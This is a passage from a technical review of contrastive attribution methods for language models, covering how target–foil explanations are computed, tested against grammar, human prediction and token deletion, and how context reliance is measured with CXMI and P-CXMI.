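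When a response includes long reasoning, a single total can also hide opposing effects, because a word in the prompt may support one step and count against another. The choice of attribution method also matters more for long responses. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed attributions for entire responses from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them by deleting tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, AttnLRP scored 0.29 on a measure where lower is better, while the paper's own method scored 0.07. AttnLRP's good results on single tokens may therefore not carry over to long responses.

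### Stating the question first

Nguyen argues that an attribution score for generated text has no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies the question. An "Attribution Contract" specifies it in five parts: the score to be explained, what stays fixed, the output in question, the process that generates it, and the features that may receive credit. Choosing a foil changes the first part, because the score to be explained becomes the difference between the target's score and the foil's.

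The choice of which features can receive credit matters most when the model has already written part of its answer. If the model's own earlier words receive most of the credit for an invented fact in a summary, the obvious remedy is to change how the model generates text. But the source document may also have contributed to the error. Scoring only the document might identify a passage that did, and the remedy would then be to change that passage.

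In Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE-1B-7B, the words the model had generated received slightly more of the attribution than the question did. The system prompt received 10% and formatting tokens 36%. Much of that 36% fell on the marker at the start of the text, which tends to attract attention regardless of content. Excluding the generated words also changed how the prompt tokens ranked by attribution. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, just over half of their top five tokens.

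Changing the score had a similar effect. Rankings based on the target's logit and on its log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, and rankings based on its probability and on its log-probability had a correlation of only 0.47. Part of this disagreement is specific to Integrated Gradients, the method used, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. At any single input, the gradient of a probability is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by the probability, so gradient times input would rank the tokens identically with either score.

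Numerical error may also explain some of the disagreement. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in the logit along the path, but in this model the median discrepancy was 121% of that change with 50 steps and 47% with 200. Nguyen traced much of it to the model's router, which selects the sub-networks that process each token and switches abruptly along the path. Freezing its selections reduced the discrepancy to 17% with 200 steps. The comparison of rankings has no baseline for how well two runs agree when only the number of steps changes, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the change of question. The evidence also covers only answers of up to 16 tokens. The main argument still holds, because two calculations that credit different sets of tokens answer different questions even when their rankings agree.

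One can also pass the credit for generated words back to the prompt, instead of leaving it with those words or excluding them. Walker and Ewetz (2025) do this in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* by treating each generated token as a step on a path. Suppose 10% of the final token's score is attributed to the first word of the prompt, 30% to the second and 60% to an intermediate token, whose own score is attributed 80% to the first word and 20% to the second. Counting only direct influence makes the second word look three times as important as the first. Passing back the intermediate token's share gives the first word 10% + 60% × 80% = 58% and the second 42%.

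Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40% in tests of faithfulness. However, their method sets negative scores to zero, because negative values would make the totals unstable as they pass along the paths. If the method were applied to a contrast, it would discard the evidence for the foil, so an analyst studying a mistake could not see which words supported the correct answer.

### Pairing a mistake with its correction

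Tan and colleagues used the correct answer as the foil to find out whether contrastive attribution can explain failures on standard benchmarks. They collected 926 failures from IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (extended tasks with software tools), MATH (mathematics problems) and EvalPlus (programming). Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, produced the GAIA2 failures, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B produced the rest. They selected a target and a foil for each failure in four steps:

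1. Four large language models each propose the earliest token at which the response went wrong. If at least two agree, human annotators check the proposal and correct it if necessary.
2. The foil is the highest-ranked of the model's ten most probable tokens at that point that would put the answer right. If there is none, the researchers look at the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and failing that they choose a foil by hand.
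3. Substituting the foil for the wrong token must lead to a correct answer.
4. The wrong token's logit must exceed the foil's by more than 1.

Finding the earliest error was the least exact step. On the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, at least two of the four models picked the same token in 56 to 74% of cases, and picked tokens within three positions of each other in 87 to 89%. Because the attribution explains a single prediction, being off by three tokens can mean explaining the wrong one. If a program went wrong when the model chose a function, a contrast at the function's first argument explains the choice of argument instead.

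The third step is meant to prove that the foil is a real correction. In the main text, the foil must recover the answer, but in an appendix it need only be one that "would plausibly lead to a more correct continuation". The second step also allows foils that the model ranked very low. In those cases the contrast still has a clear meaning, but it no longer compares two options that were both likely under the model.

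Most failures did not make it through the four steps.

| Benchmark | Failures | Share kept | Share excluded for lack of a valid foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

On EvalPlus, the researchers could not identify the first wrong token in another 43.3% of failures. The paper's counts are not entirely consistent. The percentages of failures kept imply about 196 cases, or 145 without GAIA2, but an appendix refers to "all 57 clean failure traces" from the other three benchmarks.

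Because of these exclusions, the results cover only errors that changing a single token would repair. They leave out plans that were wrong from the start and arguments that went wrong gradually, since no single token would fix them. A model that recovers after one substitution must have been able to finish the task, so the sample probably overrepresents slips compared with gaps in ability. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that errors that build up over several steps would require contrasts between phrases or whole steps.

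### What the attributions revealed

Tan and colleagues computed AttnLRP scores for each remaining case and sorted the cases into three groups. In the first, the input tokens' scores showed the cause of the failure. In the second, only an attribution graph, which shows how relevance passes between positions from layer to layer, showed the cause. In the third, neither showed the cause. The token scores were enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, and in 34 of the 57 cases sampled in the appendix. If that sample is typical, token scores explained roughly one in seven of all failures on those three benchmarks, counting the excluded ones.

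The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. In one IFEval case, a user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and wrote "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and added a comma. The target was the comma and the foil was "and", so a negative score meant that a token counted against the comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a negative score, as it did in Qwen3-4B, but it did not in Qwen3-0.6B.

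The diagnosis is less certain than it looks. Tan and colleagues also report, in a comparison of methods on the same case, that AttnLRP gave relatively high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". If both descriptions refer to the small model, the word "commas" may have had considerable influence in the wrong direction by making a comma more likely, which is a different fault from ignoring the instruction.

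Other failures came from giving too much weight to an irrelevant token. One programming task required the even digits between two numbers, a and b, in ascending order, and its examples included a case where a was larger. Qwen3-0.6B started its loop at a instead of at the smaller number. The "(a" in the function's first line, which the model seems to have copied, contributed a large part of the score for this choice. The same token contributed much less in Qwen3-8B.

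In another case, the model had repeated a user's request, as instructed, and should have continued with a pair of opening angle brackets. It wrote "First" instead, with a gap of 5.25. The token scores showed strong evidence for both outputs and no obvious reason for the outcome. The attribution graph showed that the earlier angle brackets took the lead at layer 16, but "First" made several large contributions in later layers. This shows when the wrong token gained its lead, but not why those layers favoured it.

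Mathematics gave the weakest results, even though MATH had the highest share of usable pairs. In a first round of labelling, annotators found a visible cause they could classify in only 5 of 16 MATH cases, compared with 18 of 21 on IFEval. In one problem, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41. After "1.4" it wrote "0" instead of "1". The "1" is a clear foil, but no token in the prompt is responsible for the "0". The error lies in the calculation, and Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining it may require tracing individual neurons.

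Two annotators judged whether the scores made a cause visible. They initially assigned the same outcome in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement reached 88%, but only on EvalPlus. Annotators who know that the answer broke a rule about commas will naturally look for the word "commas", so these judgements measure plausibility at least as much as faithfulness.

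The choice of foil seems to have had only a modest effect on which tokens scored highest. Tan and colleagues tried three additional target–foil pairs for each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. This is reassuring, but 12 cases are few, and the figure does not cover negative scores, which are needed to diagnose too little weight.

### Errors that disappear in other models

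Tan and colleagues then ran the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on the IFEval failures of the smallest version. In most cases, the gap between the wrong token and the foil shrank or became negative. A negative gap means that the larger model preferred the correction. The relevance scores also changed in corrected cases, where the instruction, the rest of the user's request and the model's partial answer all had negative total relevance. In uncorrected cases, the scores were nearly the same for all sizes. They conclude that larger models improve for the right reasons and not by exploiting spurious cues.

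The negative totals are weak evidence for this conclusion, because AttnLRP scores add up roughly to the logit difference between the two tokens. Suppose the wrong token's logit is 2.0 higher than the other token's in the small model and 2.0 lower in the large one. The total relevance then has to fall by about 4.0, whatever caused the change. The same applies to any method that divides up the logit difference, such as ALTI-Logit. In this study the total matches the difference even less closely, because the researchers left out special tokens and rescaled the rest. Even so, a negative total mostly adds nothing beyond the fact that the model now prefers the other token.

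How the change is distributed over the input is more informative. If the large model avoids the comma because it follows the instruction, most of the fall should occur in the words that ban commas. If it merely has a weaker tendency to put a comma after an opening phrase, most of the fall should occur in the partial answer. The instruction's relevance went from slightly positive or neutral in the smallest model to clearly negative in the larger ones, which supports the paper's interpretation, but the relevance of the other two parts also became more negative. A more direct test would be to delete the ban on commas and see whether the large model then writes the comma.

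The comparison is also biased because it includes only questions that the smallest model got wrong. Even another model of the same overall quality would probably do better on them. A fair comparison would add questions that the smallest model answered correctly and the large one did not.

Relevance also does not always become more negative as model size increases. Tan and colleagues illustrate the trend with one mathematics problem, for which the average relevance at the final position is 0.69, −1.29, 0.17 and −0.04 from the smallest model to the largest. The value for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.17, is positive again and so favors the wrong token.

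The study of training has the same weaknesses. It followed Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions, starting from errors made after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on example answers. Both the gaps and the relevance scores fell over twelve later versions. Tan and colleagues point out that the two fell most steeply at the same time, but this is expected because the relevance scores approximately decompose the gaps. The early fall in relevance came mainly from the request and the partial answer, while the instruction's relevance declined more steadily. A weakening habit would explain this pattern at least as well as closer attention to the rules would.

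### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

The study's best independent evidence comes from changing the input. For 60 failures from all four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. Masking by AttnLRP scores always succeeded and took 1.7 tokens on average. An earlier version of LRP took 2.0 tokens, while plain gradients took 3.7 and failed in 3.3% of cases. The tokens AttnLRP ranked highest evidently did support the error.

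The paper calls the success rate a "fix rate", but the test counts a prediction as fixed whenever the wrong token loses first place, even if its replacement is also wrong. Masking part of a prompt can disrupt a prediction for many reasons, and the comparison did not include masking random tokens, which would have shown how easily this happens. The test also cannot confirm the most common diagnosis, that a token such as "commas" had too little influence, because masking other words can only show that those words had some.

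Aswal and Hudelot reached a different conclusion about errors by looking at which parts of the input stood out rather than at the signs of the scores. They compared 286 correct answers with 69 in which the model had picked the wrong category, reversing the signs for the wrong answers so that a positive score always meant support for what the model had written. The facts in the correct chain of reasoning stood out almost equally in both groups. The model seems to have found the relevant facts and then used them badly, whereas Tan and colleagues' usual diagnosis in their cases was that the relevant facts had been neglected. The studies are hard to compare directly because Aswal and Hudelot tested a single 355-million-parameter diffusion model on artificial puzzles and set aside 145 answers that named the wrong character or neither category.

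## Testing whether a contrastive explanation is right

Attribution scores can show whether a model neglected the relevant facts or misused them only if the scores are right. Nobody knows the true reason for a language model's prediction, so researchers check explanations against something they can observe: the rules of grammar, how well people predict the model's output when given an explanation, or how the model behaves when its input changes.

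### Agreement with grammar

BLiMP's minimal pairs contain a word that determines which of the two endings is correct, and this word can be used to check an explanation. Yin and Neubig wrote rules that find this word automatically for five grammatical phenomena.

| Sentence so far | Target | Foil | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help | herself | himself | Katherine |
| Amanda was respected by some | waitresses | picture | respected |
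| Phillip was lifting this | mouse | mice | this |
| Even these trucks have | often | ever | Even |
| A sketch of lights | doesn't | don't | sketch |

They applied the rules to 12 sets of BLiMP sentences, although their detailed results list only 11, and measured agreement in three ways. The dot product adds up the scores of the deciding tokens. "Probes needed" is the number of other tokens that rank above the highest-ranked deciding token. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is 1 divided by the rank of that deciding token, averaged over all sentences. Suppose a method gives the words of "A sketch of lights" the scores 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6. The deciding token, "sketch", ranks second, behind "lights", so the dot product is 0.3, probes needed is 1 and the reciprocal rank is 0.5.

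The next table gives the average MRR for two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 2019) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters, 2021).

| Method | GPT-2, single-output | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, single-output | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
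| Random scores | 0.58 | | 0.59 | |

Contrast raised the MRR in all six comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. Random scores do surprisingly well because the sentences are short. In "Many people have", for example, only two words come before the verb. On GPT-2, the two single-output gradient methods did no better than random. The dot product also improved in five of the six comparisons, but for gradient times input on GPT-2 it fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

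Contrast helped most when the deciding word was further from the prediction. In sentences like the one about Katherine, the name is about three tokens before the prediction, and contrast raised the MRR of gradient times input on GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79. In sentences like the one about Phillip, the deciding word is immediately before the prediction, and contrast lowered the MRR from 0.98 to 0.60. The 0.98 is weak evidence for the single-output method, because such methods tend to give the last token the highest score whatever the sentence, and always picking the last word would score 1 here. The 0.60 is still worrying, because "this" is the only word in the sentence that rules out "mice".

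Across the sentence sets, the gain in MRR correlated with distance for all three methods on GPT-2 (0.84 for gradient times input, 0.73 for gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure). On GPT-Neo, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.41 for the gradient methods and −0.51 for erasure. With 11 or 12 sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so only the GPT-2 results are evidence for the distance effect.

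In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit the same way on nine of the BLiMP sets and two harder tasks. One task was subject-verb agreement in longer sentences that also contain a noun opposite in number to the subject. In the other, the model must complete a sentence such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" with the indirect object, "Evelyn". The deciding word is the earlier "Evelyn". The table shows the average MRR for GPT-2 Small, with every method in its contrastive form.

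| Method | BLiMP | Subject-verb agreement | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Logit (ignores mixing between positions) | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Erasure | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Gradient × input | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Distance to deciding word, in tokens | 1–4 | 8–16 | 15 |

ALTI-Logit's advantage over the simpler Logit method appears only in the agreement task, where the deciding word is far away and information has had more opportunity to mix. On the sentences that begin with "Even", ALTI-Logit scored 0.42, below random scores (0.60) and well below gradient norm (0.79). Contrastive gradient times input did no better than random scores on all three tasks. The differences between methods in this table are far larger than the gains from adding a contrast in the previous table,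 so an analyst should probably focus on the choice of method first.

The rules used to identify the correct evidence can miss some of it. Ferrando and colleagues left out two of the original BLiMP sets because sentences like "Many people have" mark the plural in both "many" and "people", and the rules count only the noun. A method that correctly reported that the model relied on "many" would lose points.

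Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, describe both studies as mainly concerned with plausibility, which is a little harsh. If a model reliably writes "herself" after women's names and "himself" after men's, the names must have influenced it. But in any single sentence, the model may produce the right form only because it is more common. Yin and Neubig also found that contrast improved agreement on every measure when GPT-2 preferred the grammatical word, but did not clearly improve it when GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical one. A faithful method should show this pattern, since the word that determines the correct form evidently had too little influence in the second case.

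### Predicting the model's choice

Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Yin and Neubig showed ten graduate students in machine learning an input to GPT-2 and two possible next words, and asked which word the model preferred. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress" or "snow" and "winter", which gave 4,000 judgements. For each pair, the student saw one randomly chosen type of explanation or none. GPT-2 was right in half the sentences, so a student who always picked the word that really came next would have predicted the model's preference only half the time.

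| Explanation | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input, single-output | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, single-output | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

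The gains from contrast are small. Based on the percentages, each row appears to cover 800 judgements, so contrast added 13 right answers for gradient times input and 12 for erasure. Yin and Neubig call the improvement significant, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between students and between word pairs and gives a p-value of 0.050. Without the adjustment, the difference for both methods together is 1.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.7, so the claim depends heavily on the adjustment. In the statistical model, the improvement is in the sentences that GPT-2 got right, whereas in the raw percentages it is mainly in the sentences that GPT-2 got wrong.

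When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did about as well as random guessing, with or without an explanation. This limits the practical value of the result, because people most often want an explanation when a model has made a mistake.

Contrast changed the students' opinions of the explanations much more than their accuracy. With erasure, it raised the share of explanations they rated useful by 18 points and their accuracy by 1.5 points. Their ratings had some basis, since they were right 71% of the time when they found a contrastive erasure explanation useful and 54% of the time when they did not. Still, the gap between the two gains is a small example of Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that an explanation can become more convincing without becoming much more informative.

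An explanation may also give the answer away. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal suggested in 2020 that researchers hide some kinds of explanation during such tests, because an explanation of the model's output can directly reveal that output. Yin and Neubig reply that scores on input words do not easily leak the answer, and that they wanted to know whether an explanation helps with the very sentence it explains. Their results partly support the first point, since an explanation that simply revealed the answer should have raised accuracy to nearly 100%, not 65%.

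The explanations may still have leaked some information about the answer. The students saw scores that depended on the choice they had to guess, and positive contrastive scores mark the words that favour this choice over the only other option. Even a gain of 1.5 points could come from this leak. A stricter test would show people explanations for some sentences and then ask them about new sentences without explanations.

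### Which alternatives share evidence

Yin and Neubig grouped foils with similar contrastive scores, such as "she" and "her" for the target "he", to find patterns that nobody had specified in advance. They joined each foil's scores from all the sampled sentences into one vector, then grouped similar vectors using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. For the target "man", one group contained "fruit", "ship", "acid", "glass" and "water". For the target "page", another contained "tabs", "icons", "doors" and "teeth". GPT-2 apparently uses similar evidence to rule out different nouns for lifeless things when the next word should refer to a person. It also appears to use similar evidence to rule out different plural nouns after a singular determiner.

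Words might be in the same group only because their embeddings are similar. To check this, Yin and Neubig listed the nearest neighbours of one word from each group. The neighbours of "fruit" were mostly other foods, such as "meat" and "tomato", and those of "tabs" included the singular "tab", so the groups do not simply reproduce the embeddings.

The researchers supplied the labels, though, and not every group fits its label. The supposedly lifeless group also contains "mouse" and "fish". For the targets "back" and "five", the published groups consist largely of very common words such as "the", "to", "a" and "in", which suggests that word frequency influenced the grouping. The researchers also did not change the supposed evidence to see whether the model's preference shifted in the same way for every foil in a group.

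With gradient times input, the target does not directly affect how k-means groups the foils unless someone rescales the scores first. Each vector consists of the target's scores minus the foil's scores, and the target's scores are the same for every foil, so they cancel when k-means compares two foils. Grouping the foils by their single-output scores on the same sentences would therefore give the same result. The target can directly affect the groups with gradient norm, because the contrastive explanation is then not the difference between two single-output explanations.

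### Where contrast changes little

Before 2022, researchers had developed contrastive explanations mainly for text classifiers. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) used the example of a classifier that labels the subject of a short biography as a dentist. The words that explain this label may depend on whether the alternative is "accountant" or "surgeon".

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found that the contrast often made little difference. They trained three kinds of model, each in three sizes, to classify texts, and compared single-output scores with contrastive ones. On two datasets with only positive and negative sentiment classes, the two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.99. The table gives the range of correlations across model sizes for two datasets with more classes.

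| Model | Five medical occupations | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

A small number of classes would explain much of this. During ordinary training, each example pushes the logit of the correct class up and the logits of the other classes down, and the pushes add up to zero. If the classifier's output weights start out near zero, the logits for any text therefore continue to add up to roughly zero. With two classes, the foil's logit F is then about −T, where T is the target's logit, so

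T − F ≈ 2T

The contrastive scores are simply twice the single-output scores, and the ranking of the words does not change. With k classes, the same reasoning gives

T ≈ (k − 1)/k × (average of T − F over the other classes)

A single-output explanation of a five-way classifier thus already contrasts that output with the average of four sensible alternatives. In a language model, the average would cover tens of thousands of tokens, most of them ungrammatical at that point in the sentence. This contrast mainly highlights the words that determine which tokens are grammatical, like "from" in the sentence about the dog.

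The T5 results fit this account. Eberle and colleagues gave RoBERTa and GPT-2 a separate output for each class, but trained T5 to write the class name as text, so it had to choose from its whole vocabulary. T5's two sets of scores differed the most, although its different architecture may also have contributed. The researchers suggest that contrast is particularly useful for generative models, and that datasets with hundreds of closely related classes might give different results. They also found that, at least for RoBERTa, the two explanations were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer, so contrast is likely to matter most when the model finds a second answer almost as probable as the first.

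They also asked annotators to mark the words in 100 biographies that explained, for example, why someone was a nurse, or why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Annotators marked an average of eight words for the simple question and four for the contrastive one, but agreed about as well across the two questions as within each. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively, though the drop from eight words to four suggests a reading more favourable to contrastive explanation. In one surgeon's biography, annotators marked "medical degree" only for the simple question. Surgeons and physicians both have medical degrees, and Lipton's account leaves such shared causes out of a contrastive explanation.

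### Deleting the evidence

To test faithfulness, researchers usually remove tokens in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and track how quickly the prediction weakens. They may also start with the lowest-scoring tokens, whose removal should do little, as *Contrast-CAT* (2025) does for text classifiers. Two related measures are comprehensiveness, or how much the prediction weakens without the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency, or how well it is preserved with only those tokens.

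A test of a contrastive explanation should track the logit gap between target and foil. In the invented example about the dog, removing "from" sharply lowers the logit of "barking" but does not change its lead over "crying". The correct contrastive score for "from" is therefore zero, but a test that tracked only the logit of "barking" would count that score as an error.

A fair comparison of contrastive and single-output scores would delete tokens in the order given by each score and count how many deletions it takes for the foil to overtake the target. A brief literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this on a generative model, though one may exist. The masking test by Tan and colleagues came close, but it compared attribution methods with each other, not contrastive scores with single-output ones. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ran masking tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,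 but attributed only the correct answer token, without a foil. *Contrast-CAT* contrasts a classifier's internal activations, not two of its outputs. It therefore remains an open question whether contrastive scores predict a modern model's choices better than single-output scores do.

Deletion tests also favour erasure, since erasure computes its scores by removing tokens. *Noiser* (2025) compared its own method with nine established ones on six models, and occlusion, another name for erasure, had the highest average of the nine on one of the tasks. These figures may be unreliable, because eight of the ten methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, for two Gemma models of different sizes.

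The amount of deleted text can distort a comparison too. Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score. If one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the test keeps 80% of them on average. If another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it keeps only 30%, even though both methods rank the words identically. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that the first method may look more faithful merely because the model receives more of the input, and proposes holding the amount of retained text constant. Contrastive explanations often concentrate on one or two words, so an uncontrolled test would keep very little text when evaluating them.

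Deleting influential text may have little effect when the output is a whole passage. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the highest-scoring sentences, regenerates the output and uses another model to judge whether the new text still supports the original statement. The paper notes that models can produce plausible text from parametric knowledge, which limits how much any removal can show.

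### Unnatural inputs and natural replacements

The most serious objection to deletion tests, which also applies to ablation in general, is that the altered text may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often this happens with Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They counted a sentence as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original film reviews in their sample. The table gives the share of unnatural sentences after different changes to the highest-scoring tokens, with the range across three attribution methods.

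| Change | Model fine-tuned on the task | General instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the tokens | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Hide them from the attention mechanism | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Replace them with a "mask" marker | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Let another model rewrite them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

For a general-purpose model, most of the standard changes produced mainly unnatural text. The figures for the fine-tuned model were low, but they may understate the problem. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning reduces a model's general knowledge of language, so the model may have become worse at detecting odd sentences.

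One way to test an attribution method is to replace the tokens it scores highest with natural text. A separate model, the editor, is trained to fill gaps in a sentence so that the result fits a given label. The test masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, and the editor fills the gaps to fit the foil, the label the tested model ranked second. If the tested model keeps its original label, another 10% are masked, up to 50%. Methods that need fewer tokens to change the label are considered more faithful. Rankings of the attribution methods were similar across editors, but for the instruction-tuned model, the rankings obtained by deleting tokens or replacing them with mask markers agreed poorly with the others.

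The study used all the attribution methods in contrastive form, so its results also show how well contrastive attribution works in absolute terms. On film reviews, with one of the editors, contrastive gradient norm had to mask an average of 33.5% of the fine-tuned model's input, compared with 44.6% for random scores. For the instruction-tuned model, the best method, erasure, had to mask 40.8%, compared with 44.8% for random scores. On news articles, no method consistently beat random scores for the instruction-tuned model. These results are discouraging because most models in use today are instruction-tuned, though the study covered only one small model and only classification.

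Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP did about as badly as random scores in most of these tests, but the study's setup may have put them at a disadvantage. The study scaled the target's and foil's explanations to the same length before subtracting them. This removes information about how strongly the input supports each label, so the result no longer explains the logit difference. The study also computed Integrated Gradients with only five steps, and Nguyen found large numerical errors in another model even with 50.

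The editor can fill a gap with any text, so it might reverse the label by replacing an unimportant word with a decisive one. In that case, the test shows that the position is a good place to intervene, but not that the original word had much influence. The averages for random scores are below the 50% limit, so random scores also led to some reversals.

Another remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a specified set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on changes of that kind. This standard is clear, but few existing models meet it. Retraining a finished model on partly erased text is expensive, and the explanation would then apply to the retrained model, not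 the original.

### A checking procedure

An analyst who has a contrastive explanation of a particular output can check it as follows, ideally before showing it to anyone else.

1. Record the logits of the target and the foil for the original input, and make sure that the gap is large enough to be worth explaining.
2. Run the same method on the same model for a few dozen minimal pairs, with the deciding word at various distances from the prediction. Compare the results with random scores and with the rule of always picking the last word. If the method does not beat both overall, choose another one.
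3. Replace the highest-scoring word with several natural alternatives, such as "baby" or "neighbour" for "dog", and record both logits each time. The gap should shrink or change sign. If it doesn't, replace the two or three highest-scoring words together, in case they carry the same information.
4. Replace the same number of low-scoring words in the same way. If the gap changes just as much, the scores have not identified anything special.
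5. Repeat step 3 with the words that single-output attribution ranks highest. If they change the gap as much as the contrastive ones do, the contrast has added nothing in this case.
6. Try other sentences with the same target and foil before making any general claim about the model, and report the sentences where the explanation failed.

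## Measuring how much an output depends on its context

Sarti and colleagues measure context reliance in four steps:

1. Give the model the full input, including the context, and let it write its output.
2. Remove the context, leave the rest of the input unchanged, and use forced decoding to make the model score the same output.
3. At each token, compare the two probability distributions over the vocabulary.
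4. Label a token context-sensitive if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The second step takes little compute because a model can score all the tokens of a finished text in a single forward pass, whereas writing the text takes one pass per token, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. The comparison requires the model's full probabilities, before any unlikely tokens are discarded. Many systems discard such tokens before sampling, and a probability of zero in either condition would make some of the measures below undefined.

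The analyst also has to choose which text to force. Sarti and colleagues use the model's own output, because a human translation may be unlike anything the model would write. Forcing a human translation instead tests whether the context helps the model predict what a competent translator wrote.

### From contrastive conditioning to P-CXMI

The idea of scoring one text under several inputs comes from research on machine translation. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT*, used it to check whether a translation system had picked the right sense of an ambiguous word. Suppose a system translates an English sentence about "the doctor" into German and uses the masculine "der Arzt". A second model scores the German sentence twice, first as a translation of a sentence about "the male doctor" and then as a translation of one about "the female doctor".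 If the first score is higher, the translation describes a man. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) used the same method to measure gender bias.

*As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) extended the method to missing content by deleting phrases from the source. In one example, a German translation leaves out the phrase "after landing", and the evaluator assigns the translation a higher probability when those words are also deleted from the English source. Human raters confirmed an omission in only 36% of the phrases the method flagged in English–German translation and 14% in Chinese–English.

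In both studies, the evaluator can be a different system from the one that wrote the translation, so the scores describe the translation. Sarti and colleagues use the same model to write and score the text, so the comparison measures how much that model relies on its context.

The second line of work asked how much translation models use the sentences before the current one. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, introduced conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI) for this purpose. For a source sentence x, its translation y and the context C, they estimate it as

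CXMI ≈ average over sentences of log [ P(y | x, C) / P(y | x) ]

CXMI is positive if the context makes the translations more probable on average. Fernandes and colleagues compute both probabilities with a single model, trained on inputs with varying amounts of context. With two separately trained models, CXMI would also reflect differences in their random starting points and training data. The context can be any additional information. *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023), for example, applied CXMI to information about the speaker and the scene.

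An average over a whole corpus cannot show which words needed the context. Fernandes and Yin, with other collaborators, therefore defined a version for single sentences and words, pointwise CXMI or P-CXMI, in *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021). For a single token,

P-CXMI = log [ P(token with context) / P(token without context) ]

where both probabilities also depend on the source and on the preceding tokens of the translation. The original formula has a minus sign and the fraction upside down, which amounts to the same thing. Sarti and colleagues print the minus sign but put the probability with context on top, so their formula gives negative values when the context helps. This is probably a slip, since they label tokens with high scores as context-sensitive. Anyone who implemented the printed formula and selected the highest values would find the tokens that the context made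 less likely.

P-CXMI can reveal kinds of context dependence that nobody thought to test. The 2021 paper looked at the highest-scoring words in translations of TED talks from English into 14 languages. Besides pronouns, these included verb forms, which earlier test sets had not covered. For example, English "made" can be translated with several Spanish past tenses, and the preceding sentences help determine which one fits.

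### Four measures and a French pronoun

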